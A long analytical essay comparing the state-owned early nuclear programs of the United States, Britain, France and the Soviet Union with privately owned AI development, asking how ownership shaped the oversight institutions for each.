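# Government-owned nuclear development and privately owned AI development: how ownership shaped the institutions that oversee each

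## The claim that ownership shapes oversight

The United States government built the first nuclear weapons and owned the plants, the laboratories and the fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). Private companies own the most capable AI models. US oversight of the two technologies also began differently. In 1946 Congress could hand the whole atomic program to a single civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Early AI oversight consisted mostly of company pledges, industry forums and testing agreements, under which a company agrees to let a government body examine its models.

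Ownership may shape oversight because an owner can give orders. A government that owns a reactor can tell the people who run it to change their methods or shut it down. A regulator overseeing a private company's property needs a law, the company's cooperation, or both.

But the idea that ownership explains the difference bundles together three claims, which need different evidence:

- Government ownership produced the single nuclear agency.
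- Private ownership produced AI's voluntary arrangements.
- Private ownership makes institution-building slower.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Perhaps Congress created one agency in 1946 because there was one program to put in it, and would have done the same if a single company had run that program. Perhaps AI companies got voluntary arrangements because the governments at the time preferred them. The claim about speed is the hardest to settle, because the answer depends on whether we measure from the first discovery or the first dangerous product, and on what counts as an institution, since companies can write a pledge in weeks.

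### Four ways ownership could matter

A government can control a technology it does not own, most plainly through legal authority. It can require a licence before an activity begins, and officials can withdraw the licence or attach conditions to it. The government may also have the legal power to forbid or halt an activity, such as running a reactor or releasing a model. The advantage of ownership is that an owner does not have to find a statute that covers the case.

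In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public waited 18 days to get one of them back. The government stopped models it did not own, but it relied on export control law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) explains that it is unsettled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on an American server.

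Ownership also gives a government information. Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that under the 1946 Act the AEC owned the technical information about atomic energy as well as the material. A government that regulates private firms has to work with what they choose to share unless it has compelled access, a legal power to inspect or obtain information without the owner's consent. The June order seems to have rested on rather little information. According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day. It is unclear whether any third party had checked the finding.

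A state program employs its experts directly or through contractors. AI development is far from this. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They conclude that governments have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. The US government once had something close to a monopoly on encryption, but lost it. Until the 1970s encryption products had no real commercial use. Then academics with government research grants invented public key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for many new applications. Vermeer describes how people at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to have the grants stopped.

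Finally, a private owner can fight back, by lobbying or in court. For two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. As banks and online shops came to depend on these products, business interests turned against the restrictions, and within a few years of 1996 new legislation and free-speech cases had largely ended them. With AI, the first lawsuit against the June order came eleven days later, though one of Anthropic's customers filed it, not Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* describes technology companies and their supporters in both US parties as opponents of robust public governance of AI.

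All four routes rest on the questionable assumption that a government controls what it owns. In *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1970s essay in the National Affairs archive, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal examined what happens when one government agency has to change the behaviour of another. According to Koppell's *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (1998), they concluded that government cannot regulate itself. Koppell thought the question had become more important as governments came to rely on contractors and quasi-public bodies. It matters for a nuclear program in which companies and universities ran government plants. If Wilson and Rachal were right, public ownership might make it easier to create an overseer but harder for that overseer to do its job.

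Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She writes that each company head can decide alone to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions, although the release itself could not kill multitudes in half an hour, as a nuclear launch could. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful for showing the danger of leaving such decisions to individuals. But the comparison also casts doubt on the idea that private ownership is the source of the danger, because the US nuclear arsenal is publicly owned and one person still decides whether to use it. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision. Public ownership makes the person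 deciding answerable to voters, which is valuable, but requiring a second person's approval would still take legislation.

### Rival explanations

The atomic program differed from AI development in many ways besides ownership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how researchers have compared the two technologies. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, then followed up their reference lists. She sorted the resulting 43 works into four groups: the early development of the two technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

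Critics of the analogy between nuclear technology and AI point to the role of non-state actors in AI research. Hatz lists five differences that authors raise: private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology; AI is intangible software; it develops unusually fast; it is hard to monitor; and people disagree about its risks. Authors mostly raise these differences as reasons for caution about copying nuclear institutions. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, which seems right. But how much of the outcome ownership caused is a separate question, and the evidence on it is thin. Hatz cites a warning from two authors she reviews that nuclear history is a sample of one.

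Five rival explanations seem worth testing.

Wartime secrecy is one alternative explanation for how nuclear oversight took shape. An article in Lawfare describes the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, as a classified, military-led effort with a single intended use. On this account, the government owned everything because it was fighting a war and keeping a secret, and Congress inherited a closed program in 1946. Government ownership and the single agency would then both be by-products of the war.

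Scarce physical material may also explain the difference in oversight. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so whoever controls those can control the technology, whether the plants are public or private. This is the main argument in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary which holds that AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, since a single Taiwanese company dominates their production, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers into China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Klyman and Piliero are a little more hopeful about chips, noting that the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. According to both pieces, hardly anything can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

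Nuclear and AI development differ in the number of developers as well as in ownership, and the two differences are easy to confuse. In 1946 there was one American nuclear program and no foreign rival had a bomb, while Klyman and Piliero count tens of firms and countries in AI. The two factors need separating because a regulator might well find one private monopolist easier to supervise than five competing public laboratories.

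Many writers point instead to agreement about the danger. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left little doubt about what nuclear weapons do. Vermeer argues that scenarios of AI catastrophe still lack the detail and rigour that nuclear ones had. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich accepts that AI has had no comparable demonstration of its danger, but finds it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people prominent in the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the bomb's spread.

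The remaining explanation is the politics of the government in office. Leading American AI companies have been privately owned throughout, so private ownership cannot explain why federal policy has changed so much. In 2024 the White House was promoting tests of the most advanced models before release. By 2026 an administration that Rasser calls "resoundingly against AI regulation" had taken two models offline with an emergency order, and in September it endorsed a "morally binding" accord with company heads. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. A new agency might not make policy much more stable, because every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why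 an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

Vermeer's study is some help with the sample of one, because it sets nuclear technology beside three others.

| Technology | Who led development | Physical assets to control? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Government | Yes | Ten states have acquired weapons, fewer than US officials feared in the 1960s |
| Internet | Government funded it, then gave private bodies control | Yes | Private groups set standards by consensus |
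| Encryption | Government until the 1970s, then academics and companies too | No | US export controls largely collapsed after 1996 |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists, with growing commercial interests | Yes | A voluntary pause held in the 1970s; a scientist broke the rules on editing human embryos in 2018 |

Encryption supports the ownership and scarce-material explanations equally well. Government lost control of encryption when it no longer owned the technology, but encryption is also the only case without physical assets to control. Vermeer puts most weight on physical assets, agreement about norms, and cooperation between government and industry, and does not treat ownership as a cause in its own right.

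Genetic engineering is harder to reconcile with the claim about speed. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, worried about the risks, and voluntarily halted some of their experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed on restrictions in 1975, and US guidelines reflected them the same year, though no government owned the technique. According to Vermeer, this approach worked because the researchers were few, shared norms and kept to narrow technical questions. He adds that commercial interests were more significant by the time of the later disputes over editing human embryos, when agreement broke down. Commercial interests may therefore affect oversight even where ownership itself does not.

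### Does private development slow governance?

Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, came close to claiming that ownership shapes oversight in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He told an audience of officers that AI's speed and uncertainty were hard enough for policymakers, and that private leadership of the technology made their task "even more difficult". He contrasted AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where government had "an early and critical role in shaping developments". In its strongest form, the argument is that a government that funds a technology learns about it as it develops and can set terms from the start, whereas with AI it gets involved late, when companies already have products, customers and rivals to beat.

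Others give further reasons to expect trouble from private ownership. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison worried in 2023 that companies battling for primacy may undervalue national interests. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI, because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post describes the American state as having gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls plans to license private developers a category error, since he expects the government to take over the most advanced work itself.

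These writers argue that private AI is harder to govern, which could also make it slower to govern, but none of them compares how long institutions took to appear under each kind of ownership. Nuclear oversight did not always develop quickly. States held the risky nuclear technologies in the 1950s, yet Röhrlich notes that they needed more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. Countries have built up their domestic regulation of nuclear power piece by piece over seventy years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). According to the AI Frontiers commentary, much of the institution-building for AI is already done, because existing bodies govern most of the areas in which people will use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing.

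Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the strongest denial, arguing that AI companies built governance before governments did and that the law later copied it. He cites DeepMind, which consulted more than thirty outside experts before it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. He also cites Microsoft, whose internal review has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019, and which once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He says the European Union's AI Act adopted the firms' system of rules, executive review and monitoring almost unchanged. If he is right, private ownership gave AI oversight institutions a head start.

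Whether the companies built institutions early depends largely on what counts as an institution. They were early to adopt rules, committees and review procedures. But Gadinis concedes that nobody independent checks whether they follow their procedures, and that OpenAI's nonprofit board, designed as a check on the chief executive, failed when it was needed. A company's review board can refuse a product, but it cannot enter a competitor's laboratory or halt a competitor's release. Doing so requires powers to compel access and block releases, which companies cannot grant themselves over one another.

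## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the agency it created

When the Second World War ended in August 1945, the US Army was in charge of an industry that had hardly existed three years earlier. The Manhattan Project had built reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to enrich uranium, and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Its plants, laboratories and offices were spread across thirteen states, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). The government held the plants, the nuclear material, the technical secrets and many of the patents. Companies and universities had done much of the work as contractors.

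The government already owned the nuclear industry, so Congress only had to choose who would manage it. That still took most of a year, and Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in command.

### Soldiers or civilians

The first proposal came from the War Department, whose officials were drafting a law before the bomb fell on Hiroshima, the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz writes in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass their bill, which became known as the May-Johnson bill after its two sponsors. It would have created a commission with sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents. Under the commission, a full-time administrator and a deputy would have held powerful positions, which the president could in some circumstances have given to military officers.

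The Army wanted tight security and a continuing role in the program it had built. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill on 9 October. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research office, told the same hearing that every nation would try to catch up with something so powerful. Representative May had scheduled only that one day of hearings. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and other scientists from the project called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion".

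The scientists wanted to publish, to work with colleagues abroad, and to be free of military rules. Under the bill, anyone who shared atomic information could be fined up to $100,000 or imprisoned for up to five years. Groups at Chicago and Oak Ridge also objected that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president, and that secrecy rules could hide their decisions from critics. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, saw no pressing problem with the bill at first.

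The opponents set up a federation in Washington with a small office and one secretary. They won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and one of the big union federations, and May gave them a second day of hearings on 18 October. Truman then withdrew his backing for the bill.

On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. *The McMahon Bill*, a chapter in a history of the Manhattan Project, lists Groves's objections to the bill: weak security, little military presence, civilian custody of the weapons, and the full-time posts, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. He persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission, and this proposal became the compromise. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman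 signed it on 1 August.

Under the compromise, the armed forces lost command of the program, but the secretaries of War and the Navy would choose a Military Liaison Committee. The AEC had to consult this committee and keep it fully informed on anything the committee thought had a military use. The committee could not overrule the AEC, but it could complain to either secretary, who could take the matter to the president for a final decision. A military officer would head the AEC's weapons division.

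Government ownership did not settle whether civilians or the military would control the program, since the government would have owned the same plants either way. The two sides hardly differed on the number of agencies, though, because both bills proposed one commission. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces the idea of putting development, production and control in one body to the American plan for international control, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. That plan may have influenced the final text, but May and Johnson had proposed a single commission eight months before Baruch spoke. The timing fits the simpler explanation that both bills proposed one agency because there was one program to hand over.

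### The terms of the Act

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president appointed the agency's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager, also appointed by the president, ran the agency from day to day. A General Advisory Committee of nine outside members advised it on science.

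Congress then turned the government's possessions into a state monopoly. All fissionable material in the country, "now or hereafter produced", became the AEC's property, and anyone who had owned some would be compensated. Nobody else could own a plant that produced such material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC could distribute material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety rules.

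Owning Hanford gave the government no control over reactors that others might build elsewhere, so Congress had to pass a law banning private plants. A legislature could pass a similar ban for a technology that the government did not own, but it would probably have to compensate the existing owners.

The act left private business a small role. Companies could mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground. They could also apply for a licence to use atomic energy commercially. Before granting one, the AEC had to report to Congress, through the president, on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

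All these bans and licences applied to any "person", which Congress defined to include companies, universities, state governments and "the United States or any agency thereof", but not the AEC. A Navy bureau that wanted its own plutonium plant would have faced the same restrictions as a private company. The president could authorise the armed forces to make weapons, but otherwise the monopoly belonged to the AEC rather than to the government as a whole.

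The patent rules were nearly as broad. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for producing fissionable material or making atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents on such inventions, with compensation. Inventors had to report these inventions to the AEC, usually within 60 days. The AEC could declare a patent on any other atomic invention "affected with the public interest", which allowed the agency and its licensees to use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

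The scientists gained less on secrecy than their victory over the Army suggests. Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the AEC decided that it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. Anyone who only had reason to believe that the data would do harm faced up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum under the May-Johnson bill. The National WWII Museum counts looser restrictions on sharing knowledge among the scientists' gains, which seems generous given these penalties, although Congress did instruct the AEC to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas.

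Congress also set up its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the program, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, which could subpoena witnesses and documents. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". No part of this arrangement depended on the government owning the plants. Few AI oversight bodies have anything comparable.

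### Ten contractors for every government employee

The commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other four commissioners were a businessman, a newspaper editor, a banker and a physicist. The commissioners first met in November 1946, and the Army agreed to keep the project going until they could take it over.

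They spent much of December on the details of property, money, staff and contracts. Truman ordered the transfer in Executive Order 9816, which took effect at midnight on 31 December. The AEC received all the government's fissionable material, all its atomic weapons and parts, and the facilities for making them, along with the technical information, patents and contracts. Truman could hardly have transferred a private industry of that size with a single order.

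Few of the people who did the work were government employees, however. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial report* (1947), the Manhattan project had just over 5,000 direct employees in December 1946, military and civilian, while its contractors had more than 50,000 people running the installations. The AEC chose to keep this arrangement in peacetime, although Buck notes that the government had previously used it only in national emergencies.

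General Electric ran Hanford and had its own atomic laboratory near Schenectady, New York. The chemical company Union Carbide took over the laboratory at Oak Ridge, and nine north-eastern universities jointly sponsored Brookhaven, a new laboratory on Long Island. At the national laboratories, the government usually supplied and owned the buildings and equipment, while universities or companies supplied the scientists and management.

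The AEC controlled these organisations through their contracts. Congress required every contract to produce fissionable material to oblige the contractor to submit reports, accept frequent inspections, obey all the AEC's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. Nobody could see restricted data until the FBI had investigated them. Companies agreed to these terms when they signed, so the AEC did not need their consent for each inspection.

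A company could refuse to sign, much as an AI developer can decline a testing agreement. But because companies could not lawfully own production reactors, one that refused had to give up that part of the business, whereas an AI developer that declines keeps its models. The ban on private ownership gave the AEC more bargaining power than the inspection clause alone could have.

Even so, the AEC's orders did not always get results. At the end of December 1947 it announced that it would concentrate reactor development at Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago. Oak Ridge lost the two reactor projects that its scientists cared about most. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), describes how the plan collapsed within seven months. The Oak Ridge scientists went on proposing reactors, and Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne, refused to judge other laboratories' plans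 because he considered that Washington's job. Although the AEC owned both laboratories, it needed the cooperation of the people in them to make the plan work.

At Brookhaven, contractors made policy for the government, which owned the laboratory. The laboratory's founders picked the site, formed a corporation and negotiated a contract with the Army by the end of 1946, before the AEC took charge. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the AEC only had to sign and pay. They doubt that it could have made those decisions itself in the confusion of 1947. So although "direct control" is a fair description of the AEC's legal position, it describes the agency's daily work rather poorly.

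### A test reactor too close to Chicago

One of the projects Oak Ridge lost was the high-flux reactor. Its designers meant it to bombard metals and fuels with an intense stream of neutrons, to find out which would survive inside later reactors. The AEC now planned to put the 30,000-kilowatt reactor at Argonne. Zinn studied the design in January 1948 and thought Argonne, his own laboratory, was too near Chicago for it.

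The AEC consulted its reactor safeguard committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, on where the reactor could go. The other members were another physicist, a chemist, a chemical engineer, an Air Force meteorologist and a public health specialist. The committee had no legal power to stop a reactor, and it advised the same agency that wanted to build this one.

The committee met at Oak Ridge on 8 February 1948 and spent two days on the plans. A running reactor builds up radioactive waste in its fuel, and the waste keeps giving off heat after the operators shut the reactor down. If the cooling water stopped, that heat could melt the metal casing around the fuel and release the waste. The committee warned that around Argonne, such an accident could endanger the 4 million people of the country's second-largest urban area.

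In April the General Advisory Committee accepted the argument somewhat reluctantly. Isidor Rabi, one of its physicists, wanted a formula to quantify the aspects of safety. Abel Wolman, the public health specialist, replied that there were too many unknowns. The advisers suggested redesigning the reactor for Argonne while also looking for a remote site.

By June the safeguard committee had decided that an ideal site would have complete AEC control of the immediate area, fewer than 10,000 people in the surrounding country, and no vital defence installations nearby. Argonne's engineers tried to compromise. They cut the design to 10,000 kilowatts, and Zinn electrically heated a fuel element in a tank of water to see whether the water's natural circulation would keep it cool. Teller watched one of the tests, and the results were good.

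This did not satisfy the committee, which said in September that it was unlikely to recommend more than 1,000 kilowatts at Argonne, a thirtieth of the original design. It could see only two grounds for a higher limit, which were proven, better safety devices or a directive from the AEC that the international situation required greater risks. The committee was "most enthusiastically in favor" of a large, remote testing ground.

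Zinn took this well. He had already told Washington that none of the AEC's existing sites met the criteria, and that for a rich country with plenty of land "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury". *Argonne National Laboratory's fast reactors in Idaho* (Blomquist, 2024) credits him with proposing the remote site to the AEC. As late as September, the agency's general manager, Carroll Wilson, had doubted that there was any hurry to acquire 400,000 acres. In October he added the testing ground to his reactor plan, which the commissioners approved on 10 November.

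Finding the land took three more months. The AEC's engineers looked at about twenty places and at first preferred Fort Peck, in north-eastern Montana. Then the US Geological Survey pointed out the advantages of an area near Pocatello, Idaho, where the Navy had a gunnery range. The AEC hired a Detroit engineering firm to compare the two sites, and the firm favoured Idaho. The AEC estimated that Idaho would also cost $50 million less to develop, according to Navy Times' *Do you know how a Navy test range became the world's premier* (2018). Teller's committee found the site acceptable on 17 February 1949, and the commissioners chose it the next day. They expected to spend $500 million there.

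No step in this sequence needed a licence, because the Act's licensing rules did not apply to the AEC. The Act also did not require a public hearing on where to put a reactor, or the consent of the state or nearby residents. The AEC told the public on 1 March, after it had made the decision. Even Senator McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, had learned of the plans only recently, and the commissioners had to soothe him in a closed session.

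Montana's members of Congress protested at open hearings in April and May. A Montana senator produced affidavits that the engineering firm's staff had spent only one snowy January day in the town near Fort Peck and could not reach the site. The affidavits were embarrassing, but Hewlett and Duncan judge that the choice of Idaho was never in serious danger. Congress had applied the ordinary law on judicial review to the AEC, so an opponent with legal standing could in principle have sued, but nobody had a right to be heard before the decision.

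The Navy was the only party whose consent held things up. It owned about half of the land and was reluctant to give it up, and by the summer of 1949 the delay, in Hewlett and Duncan's words, "bordered on the comic". Government ownership of the land was little help because a different part of the government held it.

An in-house safety committee kept a large reactor away from a large city, although it had no formal powers and several of the government's most distinguished physicists thought it was exaggerating the danger. That counts against the idea that government cannot regulate itself. But some of the credit belongs to Zinn, who ran the laboratory and agreed with the committee, which would have faced a harder test if he had badly wanted the reactor.

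The same committee was more lenient with General Electric, which wanted to build another 30,000-kilowatt reactor about twenty miles north of Schenectady. The committee feared that a distant site would reduce the company to operating the reactor instead of doing research, which would be disastrous for American leadership in atomic energy. It concluded, without enthusiasm, that a location near Schenectady might be acceptable. In September 1948 it still thought the site looked acceptable, with Schenectady, Albany and Troy at the outer edge of the zone in which an accident might do harm. The design was different and the judgement was provisional, but the committee was weighing the program's success alongside public safety, which an outside regulator would have had less reason to do.

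### Security and delay

In 1946, supporters of the government monopoly argued mainly that security required it. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed, part 2*, a history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, describes great fear that other countries would soon try to make atomic bombs. The bomb already existed, while the atomic cars and home power plants that Newsweek imagined were years away. If private companies could own plutonium, the government would have to guard against theft and leaks at every one of them. Congress wrote into the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision.

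Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson objected at the time, telling Congress in October 1945 that controls as strict as those in the May-Johnson bill would keep young scientists out of the field. In September 1949, less than three years after the AEC took over, an Air Force unit detected fallout from a Soviet atomic test. Protecting the American lead had been one of the main reasons for secrecy, and American law could not stop Soviet physicists. The Soviet test weakens the case for secrecy more than the case for government ownership of the material, because the ban on private plutonium plants still kept bomb material out of private hands in the United States.

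Later critics argue that the monopoly held back civilian nuclear power. Atomic Insights' *The First Atomic Age* (1995), an essay by an advocate of nuclear energy, blames a "socialist enterprise" for the industry's disappointments. It argues that secrecy kept out the entrepreneurs, shipowners and manufacturers who might have found uses for small reactors. Officials, large contractors and electric utilities then settled on bigger versions of a submarine reactor. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform similarly complains that the AEC put weapons ahead of electricity.

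The AEC's records support part of this. In June 1948 Oppenheimer, speaking for the General Advisory Committee, told the commissioners, "We despair of progress in the reactor program." Buck writes that military work took most of the agency's time and budget for two decades. Robert Bacher, the physicist among the commissioners, thought that work on bombs and bomb material had taken talent that could have gone into reactors.

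But Bacher also gave technical reasons for the slow pace. Radiation, corrosion and high temperatures were damaging materials far more than anyone had expected. Reactor designers lacked basic data on how metals and coolants would behave, and private designers would have lacked it too. In early 1949 the chemical company du Pont, which had worked on the wartime project, considered building the high-flux reactor. It estimated the cost at $51.6 million, compared with the laboratories' estimate of $18.1 million, and its president said that the reactor would cost more than it was worth. Bacher thought du Pont was asking too much of an experiment. A contractor's caution is weak evidence of what an entrepreneur would have done, but it does suggest that not all capable companies were eager to enter the field.

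The agency's defenders can also point to its achievements. In December 1951 an experimental reactor at the Idaho site produced a small amount of electricity. Buck concludes that within a decade the AEC had developed the technology enough for companies to take part, and that it then encouraged Congress to let them. Congress did so in 1954.

It is hard to say how much sooner private owners would have developed nuclear power. The *First Atomic Age* essay imagines a world in which Hitler and Mussolini were not active in 1938 and scientists published everything they found, and it acknowledges that this is speculative. The thought experiment removes the war along with the monopoly, so it cannot isolate the effect of ownership. A government facing the Soviet Union in 1949 would have wanted bombs first from private contractors too. The monopoly's most distinctive drawback was probably that nobody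 outside the AEC had the right to try a different reactor at their own expense.

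## State nuclear monopolies in Britain, France and the Soviet Union

Between August 1945 and November 1946, the Soviet, French and British governments each founded a nuclear program. Like the US government, they owned the reactors and the fissionable material, so none of them had to persuade a private industry before setting safety rules. Yet none of them had a separate safety regulator with legal powers within ten years, which suggests that government ownership was not enough to bring early and effective oversight.

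### Britain

The Atomic Energy Act 1946 required anyone who wanted to build a nuclear plant or produce atomic energy to get a licence from the Minister of Supply, as an opposition lawyer later reminded the House of Commons (Hansard, 1959). The same minister's department ran the nuclear program, and no outside body had to approve its reactors.

In 1954 Parliament moved the program to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation funded almost entirely by the government. The Authority had an absolute legal duty to prevent radiation injuries, and it needed ministers' permission to dispose of radioactive waste. But the government had no safety code for how the Authority should build or run its reactors.

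The Authority's site at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Neutrons knocked atoms in the graphite cores out of place, causing the graphite to store energy, and operators heated it from time to time to release that energy. The core of Pile No. 1 caught fire during this routine operation on 10 October 1957. Radioactive material escaped, and instruments detected a small increase in radioactivity as far away as London.

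Five days later the Authority appointed an inquiry under the physicist Sir William Penney, with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. The inquiry reported on 26 October. Macmillan assured the Commons that the inquiry's members had no connection with the industrial group that ran Windscale (Hansard, 1957). But Penney led the Authority's weapons work, which used Windscale's plutonium. When an MP asked for a completely independent committee, Macmillan answered that "all the people who really are the experts" worked under the Authority in one way or another (Hansard, 8 November 1957).

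Macmillan published a less technical version of the report that day, with comments from an independent medical committee. The full text did not come out until January 1988, according to a summary on Bookmate.

He also asked Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrial chemist, to chair three further committees. The first, on the Authority's organisation, reported within about ten weeks. In a letter of 21 January 1958, printed in Hansard (1958), the Authority accepted most of the committee's advice and said it was already recruiting. It could act on the advice without a new law, which is an advantage of state ownership. Six days later an MP asked about an independent inspectorate for all nuclear sites. The minister, Reginald Maudling, replied in Hansard that the Authority should study Fleck's safety report first.

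The government announced a licensing system two weeks after that, and Parliament passed it into law in 1959. Nobody could now build or run a reactor on land without a licence from the Minister of Power, who could attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate advised him. But the law exempted government departments and the Authority, so it did not cover Windscale, where the fire that prompted it had happened.

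Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, defended the exemption in the House of Lords in November 1958 (Hansard 1958). He said that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would have to be as expert as its own scientists, and that the work would be delayed without a much larger inspectorate. Maudling gave the Commons a constitutional reason as well, saying it would be "contrary to all practice for the Crown to license itself". The prime minister would instead direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' codes as far as practicable. The first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, came from the Authority (Hansard 1959).

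The state-owned electricity boards did need licences, however. They were building several nuclear power stations, while private industry had one research reactor. An opposition peer, Lord Wilmot, asked why Parliament was designing a licensing system when nearly every likely applicant was a public body. Britain's first nuclear regulator therefore mostly supervised other parts of the state.

Britain's nuclear inspectorate could be strict. In the early 1970s it stopped construction of the Hartlepool reactors because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The changes took nearly 18 months and cost the state-owned electricity company a great deal, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson and Rachal's conclusion that government cannot regulate itself.

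The exemptions took decades to disappear. Parliament kept the Authority's exemption in the 1965 Act. Fuel plants, including those at Windscale, came under the inspectorate in 1970, the Authority itself in the 1990s, and the weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield in 1997.

### France

France created a civilian atomic agency before the United States did. De Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) by ordinance on 18 October 1945. Raoul Dautry, a former armaments minister, managed it, and the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie directed the science.

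At first the CEA judged the safety of its own installations, and in 1960 it set up an internal commission to do so. A decree of December 1963 required government authorisation for large civil installations. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency recorded further orders on nuclear installations in December 1966 and January 1967. France therefore had rules well before it had a separate body to enforce them, and ministers relied on the CEA's experts to apply them.

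In 1973 the French government created a central safety service in the industry ministry, which was also responsible for developing nuclear power. The service's technical advice still came largely from the atomic energy commission (CEA), which housed the main safety institute from 1976 until the government moved it out in 2002. Parliament created an independent regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, in June 2006. Defence sites remained under a separate defence authority.

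### The Soviet Union

Stalin founded the Soviet program two weeks after Hiroshima. As chairman of the State Defense Committee, he signed a decree that created a Special Committee to supervise the work and a First Main Directorate to run it. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, led the Special Committee, and the decree also put him in charge of atomic espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* describes how the directorate organised weapons production until 1953, when the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building took over.

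The program's plutonium plant, Mayak, stood near Kyshtym in the southern Urals. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War*, writes that Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and that 17,245 workers received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958. On 29 September 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire, the cooling system of a radioactive waste tank failed unnoticed, and the waste heated up until it exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete lid. The explosion released 20 million curies of radioactive material, about two-fifths of the figure Soviet officials later gave for Chernobyl, though most of the material stayed on the site.

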